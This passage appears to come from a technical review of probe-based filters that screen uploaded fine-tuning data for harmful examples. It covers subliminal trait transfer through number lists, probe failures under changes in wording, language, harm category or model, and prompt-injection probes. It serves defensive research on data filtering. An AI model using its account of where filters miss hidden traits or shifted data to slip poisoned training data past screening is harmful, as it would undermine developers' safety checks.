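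Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is the clearest case of data influencing a model without resembling the trait it passes on. They instruct one model, the teacher, to love an animal, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student of an owl-loving teacher names owls when asked about animals and mentions them in everyday conversation. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the same effect occurs in models that also process images and grows with the amount of teacher-generated data.

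A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0+\Delta$. To first order, their outputs on any prompt differ by $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student learns to match the teacher's outputs by minimising half the squared error, its first step is $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The inner product of this step with the difference between the models is

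$$\eta\,\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, even if the prompt is unrelated to the trait. The calculation only partly explains the animal experiments, where the teacher differs from the student in its instruction rather than its weights.

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappears when they train all of a model's weights. They also found that with LoRA it depends on the rank, which limits how complex a correction LoRA can learn. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. At rank 32, the figure fell to 12.9% when they tested the model without the system prompt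 used in training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. The risk is still relevant to fine-tuning services, since LoRA is a common way to fine-tune, and Cloud and colleagues reliably produced the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service.

A filter that uses harmful answers and refusals as references has no basis for ranking lists of numbers from a biased teacher model above those from an ordinary model. The scores would depend on irrelevant features such as length, even if the teacher's trait were dangerous. An influence estimate could in principle do better because it measures how training changes the model, but an effect spread over 10,000 examples might be too weak to detect in any one of them.

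Activations may still contain a trace of the trait despite these results. The numbers must differ statistically from an ordinary model's, or the student could not learn the trait from them. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues that locates the signal in tokens where the teacher and student make different predictions. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss eliminated the effect. A developer with number lists from both a biased and an unbiased teacher could train a probe to look for the difference, but someone screening an unfamiliar upload would not know which trait to look for. They would benefit more from knowing which model generated the data and whether that model shares a starting point with the one to be trained.

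## Whether the boundary holds on new data

The third premise is that the reference sets resemble the data the filter will screen. A developer usually builds the boundary from published collections of prompts and then applies it to a customer's upload. The upload may contain kinds of harmful or harmless data that the reference sets lack, or it may use different wording or another language. The model that supplies the representations may also have changed since the developer computed the boundary. Any of these differences can make the filter rank examples incorrectly, or can leave the ranking sound but make the threshold wrong. A developer can reset the threshold with a small labeled sample, but correcting the ranking requires new reference examples.

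### How a ranking can survive when the threshold fails

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score falls by the same amount, the order stays the same, but fewer examples exceed a fixed threshold. In the Gaussian model used earlier, safe scores are centred on 0 and harmful ones on $D$, both with standard deviation $s$, and the threshold is $D/2$. Suppose that new data shift the safe average by $a$ and the harmful average by $b$. Then

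$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{D+b-a}{s\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{recall}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{D/2+b}{s}\right).$$

If the scores of both classes shift by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but the recall at the original threshold changes. The table gives results for $D=3s$. Its last column shows the highest average of the two class accuracies that a new threshold could achieve.

| Change in the scores | AUROC | Recall | Safe examples removed | Best accuracy after resetting the threshold |
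|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 93% | 7% | 93% |
| Both classes fall by $2s$ | 0.98 | 31% | 0.02% | 93% |
| Only the harmful class falls by $2s$ | 0.76 | 31% | 7% | 69% |
| Only the safe class rises by $2s$ | 0.76 | 93% | 69% | 69% |

Recall drops to 31% in two of these cases, but a new threshold fully fixes only one of them, so low recall on new data is not enough to diagnose the problem.

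### Probes on unfamiliar datasets

*False Sense of Security* trained support vector machines on the last-token vectors of seven chat models. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. The table shows the share of prompts they flagged as harmful in three collections they were not trained on: HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful, and Dolly, which is not.

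| Model | Source of harmful training prompts | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 29% | 41.7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BeaverTails | 10.5% | 12.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTails | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |

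The probes missed most of the harmful prompts in every case. Larger models did no better, and the first, middle and last layers all gave similar results.

The paper reports accuracies but no AUROC, so it doesn't directly show whether the ranking failed or only the threshold. The Dolly figures offer a clue. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. If a share $F$ of the harmless prompts and a share $R$ of the harmful ones exceed the threshold, those harmless prompts outscore every harmful prompt below it, so

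$$\text{AUROC}\le 1-F(1-R).$$

For Qwen2.5 7B trained with BeaverTails, the limit is 0.83. The Gaussian model's estimate is 0.40, which is worse than chance. The ranking had probably failed, so a new threshold would not have fixed it.

One likely reason is that both sources of harmful training prompts consist of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. AdvBench and HarmBench also consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to separate questions from instructions would do well on the familiar data but misclassify most of the new harmful prompts as harmless.

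### New wording and other languages

Two more tests in the same paper support this explanation. In the first, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent but kept the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. In the second, GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so the phrasing had evidently caused most of the false alarms.

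Vocabulary also affected the probes' results. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest collection, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, so high accuracy on such data is poor evidence that a probe detects anything beyond wording.

These tests reveal a fault in the probes' training data, so probes trained on other data may not have the same problem. Harmful phrasing always came with harmful content in that data, so training did not penalize the probes for relying on the phrasing. The models themselves could distinguish the two, since three of them classified at least 96.5% of each collection correctly when the researchers asked them directly whether prompts were harmful.

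In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models using a better-matched dataset, XSTest. It pairs 250 harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a person. Each time, Tsatsos left one type of harmless prompt and its harmful counterpart out of training, then tested the probes on them. The average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text.

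The advantage shrank on prompts from a different source. Tsatsos tested the same kind of probe on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming. AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, while the text classifier scored 0.64. Matched references therefore improve the ranking but don't guarantee a good one on prompts that other people wrote in another style. Under the Gaussian model, even the best threshold would correctly classify only about 62% to 76% of these prompts, averaged over the two classes.

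In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried to make probes ignore irrelevant differences. They computed vectors for harmful and harmless personas, found the directions in which these vectors varied most, and trained probes only on activations projected onto those directions. Across 10 evaluation datasets, these probes generalised better than probes trained on the full activations. With only a few coordinates, a probe has fewer ways to learn the style of a dataset. But the probes monitor a model's behaviour in conversations and have not been tested for filtering training data.

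Other languages are a larger gap. *False Sense of Security* used mainly English data and lists this among its limitations. The additive model from earlier suggests that if a language shifts the representations of safe and harmful texts equally, the filter needs only a new threshold for that language. A developer would therefore need a separate threshold for each language in a mixed upload. If the model handles a language poorly, its representations of safe and harmful texts may also lie closer together, and no threshold would separate them well.

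### New harm categories

None of these tests isolates the effect of a new category of harm. HarmBench and AdvBench differ from the training prompts in who wrote them and how they are phrased, as well as in the harms they cover. The types that Tsatsos left out mostly concern wording, such as figurative language, although two groups cover discrimination and privacy. A cleaner test would take one collection with labeled categories, omit one category from the references, and measure AUROC on the omitted prompts.

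The ranking may fail for some categories because a linear filter with weights $w$ responds to a new category only through $w\cdot u_{\text{new}}$, where $u_{\text{new}}$ is the direction in which that kind of harm changes a representation. If $w$ and $u_{\text{new}}$ are at a right angle, examples of the new harm score no higher than safe ones. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, report a related problem for privacy, where the direction that separates improper requests from proper ones depends on the context.

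A developer can add labeled examples of the new category to the references, but a few examples may have little effect on a filter that uses class means. If they make up 5% of the harmful set, they move its mean only 5% of the way towards the new category's mean. The developer could make better use of them by fitting a separate boundary for the category. Either way, the developer has to know that the category exists, and a random sample of the upload may not contain any examples of it.

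### New kinds of harmless data

Probes wrongly flag harmless data more often when the data sound dangerous. At the default threshold, where a probe estimates a 50% chance of harm, Tsatsos's probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of its alarming but harmless prompts, and 0% to 3% of Alpaca instructions. Under the Gaussian model, even the least favourable rates for toxic prompts and Alpaca instructions (59% and 3%) imply an AUROC of about 0.93, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for toxic against alarming prompts.

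For ordinary tasks, a new threshold may be enough, and sometimes the old one still works. Ham and colleagues' filter wrongly removed at most 5% of mathematics problems, film reviews and news articles, but 23% of AlpacaEval's general-purpose prompts. It caught at least 99.9% of the harmful prompts, but these all came from BeaverTails, so only the harmless data was new.

A threshold chosen on one dataset can fail badly on another. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Part of this drop may come from overfitting, because the probes were trained on the XSTest prompts. Choosing the threshold on prompts held out from training would avoid this.

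The references need to change to handle data that looks alarming but is harmless. The best evidence comes from a related task, detecting prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text an AI agent will read. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a text's length and its position in the conversation were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. They then added matched harmless examples to the training data, including the same conversations without the injection and harmless text in the same format. Across six models, the false alarm rate on harmless look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16%.

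For applications that also appeared in training, the new probes, with a threshold set on normal traffic, caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% before the repair. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught depended on the model and on how the threshold was set.

For a medical upload, the equivalent would be to add legitimate questions about overdoses and poisons to the safe set. Raising the threshold alone would keep more of those questions but also let through more harmful examples.

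### A changed model

Lee and colleagues tested how well a fixed boundary works after harmful fine-tuning changes the model. They first trained linear probes on the model's last-token vectors for 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on 5 to 100 harmful examples, ran the same prompts through it, and applied the original probes.

For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC stayed between 0.892 and 0.997. Across six models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, it ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. The old thresholds did much worse, with accuracy of 0.60 or less (guessing would give 0.5) in 49 of 72 combinations of model, layer and training run. Accuracy tended to be lowest where the average score had moved furthest.

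They then reset the thresholds using only harmless prompts, choosing the score that 5% of 100 such prompts exceeded. They tested the new thresholds on the other 100 harmless prompts and all 200 harmful ones. Accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.97 across four models. Some of the reset thresholds therefore did worse than a filter that flagged everything, which would score 0.67 on this mixture.

Differences in the ranking can explain most of this range. If exactly 5% of harmless prompts exceed the threshold, the Gaussian model gives a recall of

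$$R=\Phi\!\left(\frac Ds-1.645\right).$$

An AUROC of 0.995 then implies 98% recall and 0.97 accuracy on the test mixture, while an AUROC of 0.75 implies 24% recall and 0.48 accuracy. Harmless prompts are enough to control false alarms, but they can't restore a separation that the model has partly lost or show how many harmful prompts the new threshold misses.

A stricter test with Llama used separate sets of prompts to train the probe, reset the threshold and measure the results. AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a classifier that used only words. Resetting the threshold raised the average accuracy over the two classes from 0.602 to 0.713. When Lee and colleagues reset the threshold for a model fine-tuned on harmless data, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points, so resetting a threshold that still works can make it slightly worse.

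A developer can prevent the scores from drifting during training by computing all representations, for both the references and the upload, with one model whose weights stay fixed. Drift would be dangerous in a filter that scored each batch with the latest weights. At some layers in all four models, the old threshold's accuracy on the test mixture fell to about a third, the same as a filter that passes everything. Harmful examples that passed the filter early could therefore make it easier for later ones to pass.

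Ham and colleagues freeze their filtering model during fine-tuning. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (*Learning to Stay Safe*, 2026) also use a frozen probe on a fixed reference model while training another copy. They respond to risky data by strengthening a penalty that keeps the trained copy close to the reference, rather than by removing the data. They report AUROC above 0.9 on both familiar and held-out data, but the best layer varied between model families, so they combine scores from several layers.

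Even a provider that keeps its model fixed will eventually replace it. Tsatsos applied probes trained on base models to chat and reasoning models derived from those base models. The direction from the safe mean to the harmful mean had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In the Gaussian model with round classes, a rotation by $\theta$ reduces the separation from $D$ to $D\cos\theta$, so a rotation of 30 degrees would lower an AUROC of 0.92 only to 0.89.

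The measured losses in AUROC were even smaller, at most 0.011 on XSTest and 0.015 on OR-Bench. In 11 of the 16 comparisons, AUROC rose, by up to 0.053. The threshold was less stable. The probes flagged 29–42% of the alarming but harmless prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models. A developer who still has the reference examples can run them through the new model and recompute the boundary and threshold without new labels.

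### Checks before relying on a filter

People who know of a filter may prepare data to pass it, and Ham and colleagues concede that attacks on their own filtering model could compromise safety. For data that nobody has designed to evade the filter, a developer can learn a good deal from four checks:

1. Test on held-out sources. The developer should measure the filter on harmful and harmless collections that supplied none of the references, with the threshold already fixed. Reporting AUROC, recall and the share of safe examples removed would show whether the ranking or the threshold has failed.

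2. Match topic and length. A question about breaking into a neighbour's house could be paired with one of equal length from someone locked out of their own. The filter should score the first higher. It should also clearly outperform a classifier that sees only the length of each text and another that sees only its words.

3. Set the threshold on a labeled sample of the actual upload. With 100 harmless examples and a target of 5% false alarms, chance alone typically shifts the true rate by about two percentage points. The sample should include any harmful examples the developer can find, because harmless ones reveal nothing about recall.

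4. Label a random sample of both the removed and the kept data. Suppose that a filter removes 500 of 10,000 examples, and that 60 of 100 sampled removals are harmful. That suggests about 300 harmful examples among the removals. If 3 of 300 sampled kept examples are harmful, about 95 harmful ones remain and recall is about 76%. But 3 in 300 is compatible with anything from about 20 to 275 remaining, which puts recall between 52% and 94%. Labeling more of the kept data would narrow this range most. Because readers can't recognise safety-degrading examples, the developer also has to train a model on the kept data and measure its attack success rate.
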